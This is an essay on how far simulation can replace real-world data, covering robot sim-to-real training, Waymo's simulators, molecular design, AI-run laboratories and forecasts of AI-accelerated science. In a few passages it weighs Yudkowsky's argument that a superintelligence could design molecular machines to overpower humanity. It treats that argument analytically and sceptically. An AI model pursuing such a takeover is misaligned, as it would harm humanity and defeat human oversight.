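An agent can also use a simulator to check a single decision, which leaves the simulator's errors little time to build up. In the online shop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate each one first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65%, and GPT-4o's from 29% to 34%. Allowing 50 checks helped GPT-4o a little more but cut Claude's gain to one point. The researchers say repeated checking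 changes how the agent behaves, but more checks also give the simulator more chances to wrongly predict success.

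## Robots and driverless cars: simulation where real trials are slow or dangerous

An agent learning office work in a simulator could usually practise on the real software instead, and most of its failures would do little harm. A robot that fails may break a plate or its own fingers. The roboticist Jang (2021) wrote that five-fingered robot hands and four-legged robots lasted only a few hundred trials before they began to wear down or break. A worn hand also moves differently from the one a network learned to control. After every attempt, somebody has to reset the scene. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that real settings may offer neither easy resets nor accurate simulators.

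Training data is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but robots need records of the commands sent to the motors, how hard the fingers pressed and what happened next, which few people had a reason to keep. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two researchers from the robotics company Physical Intelligence believe that larger models and more varied data will bring progress in robotics, as they did in language and vision. But a 2026 article in Understanding AI puts the largest public collection of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, at only 3,500 hours, which is less than a quarter of the time a four-year-old has been awake.

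To collect more training data for robots, some companies pay people to steer them with virtual-reality headsets, or to do chores in gloves that record their movements. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free so that it could film the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits recent progress largely to two cheap methods of recording demonstrations, which it considers more important than the early models that combined vision, language and action. Robots that did useful work would record data all day, but they need data before they can do that work. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

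### Making reality one more variation

Simulated practice avoids the breakages and the waiting, but a simulator of physical contact is never exact. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a 0.3 kg mug. Friction at each finger can support at most $\mu N$, where $N$ is the force of the grip and $\mu$ is a number that describes how well the surfaces hold each other. The mug stays up if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

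where $m$ is its mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, a grip of 2.9 newtons is enough, and a robot that practises there may settle on 3. If the real glaze has a $\mu$ of 0.3, the robot needs 4.9 newtons and drops the mug. This is a small example of the sim-to-real gap.

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next, so that the real world looks to the robot like one more variation. If the friction coefficient $\mu$ varies between 0.2 and 0.8, a robot that can't tell which value applies has to grip with 7.4 newtons every time. That is fine for a mug but might crush a paper cup. A robot with a memory can instead grip lightly at first and tighten if it notices a slip.

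### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used this method at OpenAI to train a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software calculated which faces of the cube to turn. Neural networks located the cube with cameras and moved the fingers to make the turns.

The simulator had to be roughly accurate before randomisation could help. The real and simulated hands moved visibly differently when given the same commands, so the researchers added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusted them to match recordings of the real fingers. Their first simulated cube had sharp edges and jammed unless its faces lined up almost perfectly, which they fixed by bevelling the edges by 1.4 mm.

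Training began in a single simulated world whose settings came from measurements of the real robot. A program then repeatedly set one property to the end of its permitted range and tested the network there. It widened the range if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, the cube could be 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and weigh 36 to 158 grams, and gravity could be 6 to 14 m/s². Friction, motor delays, lighting and the look of every surface varied too. The network for the cube accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

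Randomised images cut the vision network's error in judging the cube's orientation on real images from 129 degrees, which is no better than random guessing, to 7.8 degrees. In simulation, the error rose from about 4 degrees to 6.5.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing the other ranges on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. Both networks trained for about two weeks. With ranges that people had chosen by hand, the network averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation, out of a possible 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of training by averaging the logarithms of the ranges' widths:

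$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\text{high}_i-\text{low}_i)$$

where $d$ is the number of ranges. By this measure, the automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. Nobody could have guessed from the simulated scores that one network would do about five times as well as the other in reality, although ten real trials of each leave much room for chance.

The researchers tested their best network on the cube itself in ten trials. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied the same scramble, which is as hard for the fingers as solving a scrambled cube.

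| How the system tracked the cube's faces | 15 face turns | 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Almost every scramble needs fewer than 26 turns, so the right-hand column is close to the worst case. Even the camera version used a modified cube, with a corner cut off each centre sticker to show which way it pointed. The hand could still turn faces while wearing a rubber glove, or while somebody poked the cube with a plush giraffe, though the researchers didn't measure how often it succeeded.

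The network also had a memory, which it used much as the robot with the paper cup would. In simulated tests, turning the whole cube over took about 5.6 seconds at first and about 4 seconds after some practice with that particular cube. From the memory, a separate small network could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, up from chance at the start of a trial. The network had learned in simulation how to find out what sort of cube the hand was holding, but the size of the real cube was a fact about the starting state, and the hand still had to handle the cube to learn it.

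### Walking, and picking things up

Understanding AI reports that by 2026, practically every company that made humanoid robots taught them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The company Figure says it gets years of simulated practice in a few hours, and that the resulting network works on the physical robot. Skild says that after the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator, its network could control a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Both companies are describing their own products, but the wide use of the method is good evidence that it works.

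Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk because the builders know the robot's body from its design, and the ground varies in only a few ways that matter, such as slope, height and grip. A robot that places a foot slightly wrong can usually correct itself with the next step. Gripping is harder to simulate because whether an object slips can depend on tiny irregularities in the surface and on how much the fingertip bends. Mistakes are also harder to correct, since a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage.

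Trial and error also works badly when success almost never happens by accident. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail, but it didn't learn when they rewarded only success. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours, but its awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, partly because the simulator modeled friction imperfectly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used better technique.

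*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tests how far variety can make up for such errors. Its developers wrote a program that draws on more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes, places movable objects in them and generates demonstrations. According to Understanding AI, the network trained on 5,704 hours of these demonstrations, more than ABC-130K contains. It could then control a real robot to put an apple on a plate and complete several other tasks. But the developers used only rigid, hinged or sliding objects, which today's simulators handle well enough, and left cloth, rope, liquids and fitting pegs into holes for later work.

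Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, thinks that enough variety in simulation can close the gap, and Pathak agrees. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less hopeful. The Rubik's cube result supports the optimists, since turning the cube's faces involves a lot of contact. But it took months of work on a single object, and the hand still dropped the cube often. For contact-heavy tasks, the RAI Institute prefers to have people work with hand-held grippers identical to the robot's. These can record the forces in a real assembly job, so nobody has to write a formula for friction.

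### How much of the data has to be real?

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, objects to all these substitutes in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. The title compares them to a spork, which is a poor version of both a spoon and a fork. Simulators, videos of people and hand-held grippers each resemble a working robot in some ways and differ in others. A network can use what it learns from them only for behaviour that works in both settings, and only if it treats the two settings alike. But a more capable network distinguishes the settings better, so the useful overlap shrinks as networks improve. A developer can hide the difference, for example by withholding information that reveals it, but this also makes the network less capable. Levine concludes that real robot data should be the foundation, with substitutes as a supplement.

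His company has bet on this view, while Skild has bet largely on simulation. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its π*0.6 model improved by learning from its own attempts on real robots. On some of the hardest tasks, it got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often. These are the company's own figures, and they include no comparison with the same amount of simulated practice.

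Some readers found Levine's conclusion obvious. One replied that the useful question is how much real data a robot needs, since a tennis player can learn most of the necessary skill through drills before facing real opponents. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than networks' ability to detect them. This seems more plausible for images than for friction, because there are many more photographs of the real world than measurements of contact.

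In a 2025 paper, Russ Tedrake's robotics lab at MIT tested how well a robot learned to push an object across a table, using camera images, when trained on different mixtures of simulated and real demonstrations. Simulated demonstrations helped greatly when real ones were scarce, but beyond a certain number, adding more did not improve performance. Adding real demonstrations raised that performance ceiling. For pushing, accurate physics in the simulation also seemed to matter more than realistic images.

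The same experiments complicate Levine's argument, because the best networks had learned to tell simulation from reality. This probably helped because they also had real demonstrations, from which they could learn what to do differently on the real table. A network trained only in simulation might detect that reality looks different without having learned how to respond. The results therefore support Levine's advice to build on real data more strongly than they support his worry about networks that detect the difference. But they come from one simple task, and folding a shirt may need a different mixture of simulated and real data.

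### Can physics be played like chess?

Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem is easier to solve for cars, because a car with a human driver can record useful data from its first day. Cars are also a good test of an argument between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his reader Isaac King.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee argued that chess misleads people about AI. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so more computing power always helps, whereas most important tasks depend on knowledge that people have to collect. King's comparison of physics to the rules of chess was a reply to this essay. He granted that the real world offers far more possibilities than the 35 or so moves in a typical chess position. But chess already has too many lines of play to search, so programs ignore most of them and use rules of thumb. King wrote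 that hidden information needn't stop a planner either, since it can assign probabilities to whatever it can't see.

King is right that the number of possibilities doesn't settle the matter. His examples include programs that play the video games StarCraft and Dota 2, which have hidden information and vastly more options than chess. But those programs practised in the games themselves, where software applies the exact rules, and no such software exists for a street. King also suggests feeding a huge AI model the data from physics experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider, which by his figures produces more than a petabyte a day. He thinks a model that could predict physics could also predict people, since people are physical systems. But collider data could at best help the model learn the laws of physics. It wouldn't show whether a particular cyclist is about to turn left, because that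 depends on the cyclist's plans, which are part of the starting state.

Lee took King to be proposing that AI systems practice in a simulated world. In his reply in Understanding AI, he accepted that this can work for simple mechanical tasks, such as those done by OpenAI's robot hand, but argued that for anything harder, developers need real data before they can build an accurate simulator. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee put the simulated distance at 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. He thought the simulator was good because Waymo could check it against the real miles.

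Lee's main example of something too hard to simulate was a police officer directing traffic. He wrote that an accurate simulation would have to include the officer's brain as well as the body. But drivers don't model an officer's neurons, and a simulator needs only a realistic range of gestures and reactions, which coarse-graining can provide. That range has to come from recordings of real officers, so Lee's broader point about data still holds.

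His example of a rocket is more convincing. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. A simulator that includes sloshing can help prevent this, but engineers who don't know about the problem may leave it out. Domain randomisation wouldn't help them, because it varies only the properties already in the simulator.

### Waymo in 2026

Some of Lee's observations about Waymo are now out of date. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Earlier in the year, the company said they were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they match the 2021 figure of 20 million real miles about every five weeks.

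Lee wrote that Waymo's software crashed much less than people did but didn't seem to have reached superhuman driving ability. Judged by crashes alone, the case for calling it superhuman is now strong. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

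These comparisons are Waymo's own, and its benchmarks for human drivers cover only surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that the research, some of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed. It also reports that analysts see limits in the data, because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since at the average American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

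The figures also do not show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo's real mileage has grown more than thirteenfold since 2021 and its sensors and networks have changed.

Lee also noted that Waymo didn't yet take passengers on freeways without a driver, presumably because it wasn't confident that this was safe. Waymo began doing so in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

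Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February, a learned simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates both the images a car's cameras would capture and the readings from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, rearrange the traffic, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what the car's own sensors would have recorded. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

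Waymo says that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, while Genie 3 had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. In terms of the data-processing inequality, those videos are extra data, so the simulator can contain facts that Waymo's cars never recorded. Developers can now simulate an elephant that their own cars have never encountered, but somebody still had to film elephants, so this changes Lee's argument without refuting it.

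The simulator can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to see whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. The recording can't confirm the answer, because it shows only how other people reacted when the car gave way. Waymo's announcement reports no test of whether simulated drivers and pedestrians react as real ones would. Even in a simulated drive that looks perfectly realistic, another driver might brake when a real one would not.

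Lee's example of the police officer remains a fair challenge. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that delays to emergency vehicles rarely appear in the crash data companies must report to the government, so a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still handle such scenes badly. Practice with simulated ambulances and officers may help the cars recognise these situations, but it can't show them which street the police have just closed. A car has to get that information from the officer's signals or from one of the people Waymo employs to advise its cars remotely.

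## Nanotechnology and laboratory science: can simulation replace experiments?

Robots can learn to walk in a simulator because engineers have measured their motors and joints, but nobody has measured the parts of a machine that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious problem for molecular machines, devices a few millionths of a millimetre across whose parts are single molecules. Cells contain many of them, and the engineer Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that people could build others, including some made of stiff, diamond-like materials.

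Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could design molecular machines quickly, and he uses this in his argument that it could overpower humanity. That argument depends partly on whether an AI could use only existing data and computation to design a machine that works the first time somebody builds it.

### Does the designer need a perfect simulation?

Nikita Sokolsky (2022) argues in *Contra EY* that an AI could perfect its inventions in a simulated world only if it could simulate physics both perfectly and efficiently. Many of the relevant problems seem to be NP-hard, meaning that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

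Both requirements are stricter than a designer needs. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most ordinary proteins well. NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases, but an engineer can choose easier cases and accept approximate answers. Sokolsky's objection does hold against anyone who expects perfect simulation to make all testing unnecessary.

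*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) grants that physicists probably know every law that matters for nanobots. But nobody can solve the equations for large systems, so researchers use simplified models and check them against experiments. The post contrasts this with electronics, where an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already tested how each chip behaves. It argues that no comparable parts exist for molecular machines, so an AI would need good laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

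### What AlphaFold implies

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the same style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. In 2008, he writes, people told him that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding, though he had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold, a system much weaker than a superintelligence, later learned to predict the structures of natural proteins.

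His reply refutes one version of the argument, that no computer would predict how proteins fold because simulating the physics required too much computation. But AlphaFold avoided the physics by learning from laboratory records and related sequences. Diamond-like machine parts have no archive of measured structures and no families of related designs produced by evolution, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence about whether an AI could design them.

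Whether simulation can replace experiments may depend on what the machine is made of. An AI that designed a machine out of proteins could use everything AlphaFold learned. But according to the post, knowing a protein's shape doesn't show what the protein does.

### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that a designer can choose which problem to solve. Natural selection did not favour proteins for being easy to predict, but an engineer can reject any design whose behaviour is hard to calculate.

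Experience with artificial proteins partly supports him. David Baker's group at the University of Washington designs proteins that don't exist in nature, many of them unusually stable. In 2023 the group used a neural network called RFdiffusion to design proteins that would stick to five chosen targets. They made about 100 designs for each target, where earlier methods had often required thousands of attempts, and 19% of the designs stuck at least weakly. The rest failed, although they had looked right on the computer, and sticking to a target is much simpler than working as a machine. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues in the same group made protein axles and rings that fitted together as planned. The parts could take up different positions, but they had no energy source to turn them in a chosen direction.

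DNA is even more predictable, because each of its four bases pairs with one particular partner. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape by adding short strands that pin it together. Researchers now design such shapes by computer, and many form at the first attempt. So molecular engineers have some well-understood parts, contrary to what the post suggests, but learning how DNA behaves took decades of laboratory work.

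In his book *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter quotes under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, Drexler explains how engineers work with incomplete knowledge. He writes that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. They use the measured strength to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and add a margin of safety. They can also confine what they can't predict, as a water pipe does when it contains unpredictable swirls and still delivers water to the tap.

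Drexler's examples show that a designer can do without a perfect simulation, but the examples still depend on measurements, because someone had to test the steel by pulling on it. To set a margin of safety, a designer also needs some idea of how wrong the calculation might be. A margin works well for stiffness, since the designer can make a doubtful part thicker. It helps less with a chemical reaction that has to attach an atom in one place and not in the place next to it.

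### The cost of quantum chemistry

Predicting whether such a reaction will work requires calculating what the electrons do. The force fields used to simulate protein folding generally can't do this, because they treat chemical bonds as permanent.

An exact quantum calculation becomes exponentially harder with each added electron. Chemists often use an approximation called CCSD(T), which accounts for the ways electrons avoid one another in pairs and, roughly, in threes. For ordinary small molecules, its energies are usually within about 1 kcal/mol of the truth. In its standard form, the work grows with the seventh power of the system's size $N$, whereas cheaper methods grow with about the third power. Doubling the system therefore multiplies the work by

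$$2^7 = 128 \quad\text{or}\quad 2^3 = 8$$

Suppose that both kinds of calculation take an hour for ten atoms. The times for larger systems would be:

| Atoms | Work grows as $N^3$ | Work grows as $N^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 | 114 years | 11 billion years |

Each of these times is for a single arrangement of the atoms, but simulating a reaction requires thousands. Faster computers help surprisingly little. A machine a million times faster could handle a system 100 times as large with the $N^3$ method, but only about seven times as large with the $N^7$ method.

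Better algorithms can help more. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, so a program can skip much of the work. In 2013 Frank Neese's group used this shortcut to calculate the energy of crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms, using a version of CCSD(T). A commenter under the post mentions FermiNet, a neural network from DeepMind that learns how a molecule's electrons behave from the equations of quantum mechanics, without any laboratory data. The largest molecule in its first paper, from 2020, had only 30 electrons. The commenter worries that a superintelligence could quickly find algorithms that would take people decades to discover. The table doesn't rule that out, because it covers only methods people have already invented.

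### Density functional theory and its imitators

The most widely used of the cheaper methods is density functional theory (DFT). A full description of 100 electrons depends on 300 coordinates, three for each electron. With only ten possible values for each coordinate, it would need $10^{300}$ numbers. The electron density, which gives the average amount of electron at each point in space, depends on three coordinates and would need 1,000 numbers. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is nevertheless enough, in principle, to determine a molecule's lowest energy. In practice, chemists divide the energy into four parts:

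$$E[n] = T_s[n] + \int v(\mathbf r)\,n(\mathbf r)\,d\mathbf r + E_H[n] + E_{xc}[n]$$

Here $n$ is the electron density. The terms are the kinetic energy of electrons that don't interact, the electrons' attraction to the atomic nuclei, the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud, and a correction for everything else. Nobody knows the exact formula for the correction, so chemists have proposed hundreds of approximations, many of them fitted partly to experiments or to more accurate calculations.

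The common approximations have known weaknesses. They tend to underestimate the energy barrier that a reaction has to cross, and they do badly on stretched bonds and some metals. Many also need an extra term for the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules. Small errors in a barrier matter because the rate of a reaction depends on it exponentially:

$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E_{\text{barrier}}/k_BT}$$

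At room temperature, an error of 3 kcal/mol in a reaction's calculated energy barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 150. If the reaction that builds a part competes with one that ruins it, an error of this size can reverse the prediction of which is faster.

Neural networks can now imitate DFT. In 2025 Meta and its partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours to produce. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helped build it, says networks trained on such data can predict forces about 10,000 times faster than DFT. This allows simulations of much larger systems for much longer.

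The networks also learn DFT's mistakes, and they are less reliable on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data, which may include the parts of a new kind of machine. Developers can correct some errors by using a slower, more accurate method on small fragments. The commenter who mentioned FermiNet recommends this kind of check, along with comparisons against the many measurements already on the internet. Both are sensible, but calculations on fragments miss effects that appear only in the whole part. And if two approximations agree on every measured molecule but disagree about the new part, researchers need a better calculation or a new experiment to find out which is right.

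### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that even very intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. An AI might realise that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a faster test. It could run many unreliable tests at once, combine several questions in one complicated test, or build equipment that runs tests more quickly. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

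Some of these savings are easy to calculate. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds has a certain effect. Testing each compound separately could take 1,000 tests, but ten are enough. A chemist numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that have the effect show which digits of the compound's number are 1, and the rest are 0. The chemist can test all ten mixtures at the same time. This method fails if several compounds have the effect, or if one compound blocks another.

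Running many unreliable tests has a limit too, because averaging reduces only random error. If each result is off by about 10% at random, the average of 100 results is off by about 1%. But if a faulty instrument makes every result 3% too high, the average will also be 3% too high, however many tests the AI runs.

Their main example is Einstein. They say that general relativity wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse photographs of 1919, but that the delay didn't slow progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The dates are slightly wrong, and the correct ones help their case. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published a prediction that starlight would bend only half as much as general relativity predicts. Rain spoiled an attempt to test that prediction in 1912, and war prevented another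 in 1914. By 1919, Einstein had found the right figure by reasoning and had checked his theory against Mercury's orbit.

But the example depends on data that astronomers had collected over about two centuries, mostly for other reasons. An AI designing the first machine of its kind might find no comparable data, because artificial molecules, unlike Mercury, can't be measured until someone makes them.

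Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a navigation satellite whose clock could run with or without Einstein's correction, as an example of preparing for both possibilities. Preparing for both was easy because there were only two theories, and each predicted a definite clock rate. A machine with ten uncertain properties, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations. The satellite's controllers also ran an experiment in 1977, leaving the clock uncorrected for about 20 days. It gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and they then switched on the correction.

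### Laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments

The best recent evidence for needing fewer experiments comes from Wang Haozhe's group at Duke University, which grows semiconductors a few atoms thick. According to 科学网's *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026), a student expected to spend months finding the right furnace settings. The group gave an AI system the published papers and details of the group's equipment, and the material grew on the first attempt using the system's settings. The papers alone would probably not have been enough, because Wang says many published recipes work only on the equipment of the laboratory that wrote them. This is one success, described by the scientist responsible for it, and other people had already grown the material.

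Other groups use AI to do experiments faster. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an automated laboratory built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities. It mixed ingredients in tiny flowing droplets, measured how brightly the resulting crystals glowed, and used each result to choose later recipes. It carried out 120 experiments in 12 hours and found brighter crystals. Even with only three settings of 20 values each, trying every combination at that speed would take 33 days, so choosing the experiments matters as well as running them quickly.

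AI systems can also propose far more hypotheses than laboratories can test. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combined databases about yeast with measurements of its chemistry and produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers tested hypotheses about five of the amino acids and found several new interactions. Robots did most of the physical work, but people still had to carry out some steps.

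For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven language models to find new insulating materials that would carry heat out of computer chips. It checked their proposals with density functional theory (DFT), a method of simulating materials. All seven models succeeded by that standard, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four materials per run. But only one material across all the models had a plausible method of manufacture, and the company is still trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

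In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had attempted 58 compounds, most of which calculations had predicted to be stable, and made 41 of them. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and argued that none of the compounds was new. In many cases, the calculations had placed different metals in separate, orderly positions, but the critics argued that the metals in the real crystals were probably mixed at random, as in compounds that chemists already knew.

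Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures* (2026) reports that a robot learned to stack sheets of graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, at the precise angle that can make them superconduct. Of 16 finished devices that the researchers cooled and measured, nine superconducted, which the article calls a success rate above 56%. But the robot had attempted 44 transfers, so about 20% of its attempts produced a superconductor.

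Anthropic's researchers used its AI model, Claude, to search a database of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in animal cells. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that the researchers then put candidate genes into bacteria. Fifteen produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised that the search found candidates, because earlier work had pointed to them. He thought the real advance was the experiment showing that the particles form. Nobody knows what vaults do in either bacteria or people.

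### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, is about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

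In a 21-hour search, about 950 copies of Claude collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and picked about 20 for closer study, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. One copy noticed a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals beside a gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It found the pattern by reading sequences that other people had collected, without simulating the virus.

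Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had found them in 2022, and a patent application from 2023 includes them. His group hadn't published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper while using it for work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

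Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre later told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests.

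The published evidence doesn't settle this. Yoon and colleagues say that records of the session show Claude noticing the repeats in the raw DNA. This supports the claim that it spotted the pattern itself, but not the claim that people gave it little help in deciding where to look. The Irish Times notes that the scientists supplied five example enzymes and did not publish their exact instructions. Publishing the instructions and complete records of the search would help outsiders judge.

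The search could find the repeats but not their purpose. Data from another group's 2022 experiment showed that infected bacteria make many small RNA molecules from the repeated DNA. Anthropic's laboratory put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw such molecules again. As Perfil reports, the company has not shown that the enzyme copies RNA into DNA, that it uses these molecules, or that the system can edit genes. Anthropic's scientists now have to test these possibilities in the laboratory. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively.

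## Forecasts of AI progress that treat information as the limit

Anthropic's search for new enzymes took 21 hours, but nobody has yet finished the laboratory work needed to find out what they do. Forecasters disagree about how often scientists will have to wait for experiments after AI has done its part. Some expect fast, cheap AI thinking to speed up research enormously, while others expect research to go only as fast as new data arrive.

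### Two models of a bottleneck

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a three-hour shopping trip. The shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72 minutes, which makes the trip only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

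Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split work between processors. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

In research, $p$ would be the share of the time that goes on thinking, and the rest would be waiting for results.

The law treats the slow part as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that it seldom is, because a clever researcher can find ways to need fewer or faster experiments. Economists have a more flexible formula, which lets one ingredient partly replace another:

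$$Y=\left(aL^{r}+(1-a)D^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is the output of research, $L$ is the amount of thinking, $D$ is the amount of data, and $a$ is the weight given to thinking. The number $r$ describes how well thinking can replace data. The table shows what happens when thinking increases but data don't, with $a=0.5$ and $D=1$.

| Amount of thinking | Output if $r=0.5$ | Output if $r$ is close to 0 | Output if $r=-1$ |
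|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

When $r$ is negative, output can never exceed $(1-a)^{1/r}D$, which is 2 in this example. Only more data can raise that limit. Amdahl's law is the case $r=-1$, with $a$ as the share of time that can be sped up. Putting in $a=2/3$ and $L=10$ gives the 2.5 from the shopping trip.

Much of the disagreement about AI and science is therefore about $r$. Nobody has measured it for science as a whole, and it probably differs between fields.

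### How far thinking can replace data

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, which he calls "thinkism" on his blog, The Technium. He argues that no AI could work out how the human body ages by reading every existing paper, or use past nuclear experiments to produce a working fusion reactor in a day. In another essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he lists data, experience and creativity among the other things needed to solve problems.

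Kelly argues convincingly against the idea of an instant transformation, but his argument has little bearing on slower change. He expects AI to speed up discovery, and an AI that did ten years of medical research in one year would still have to run experiments.

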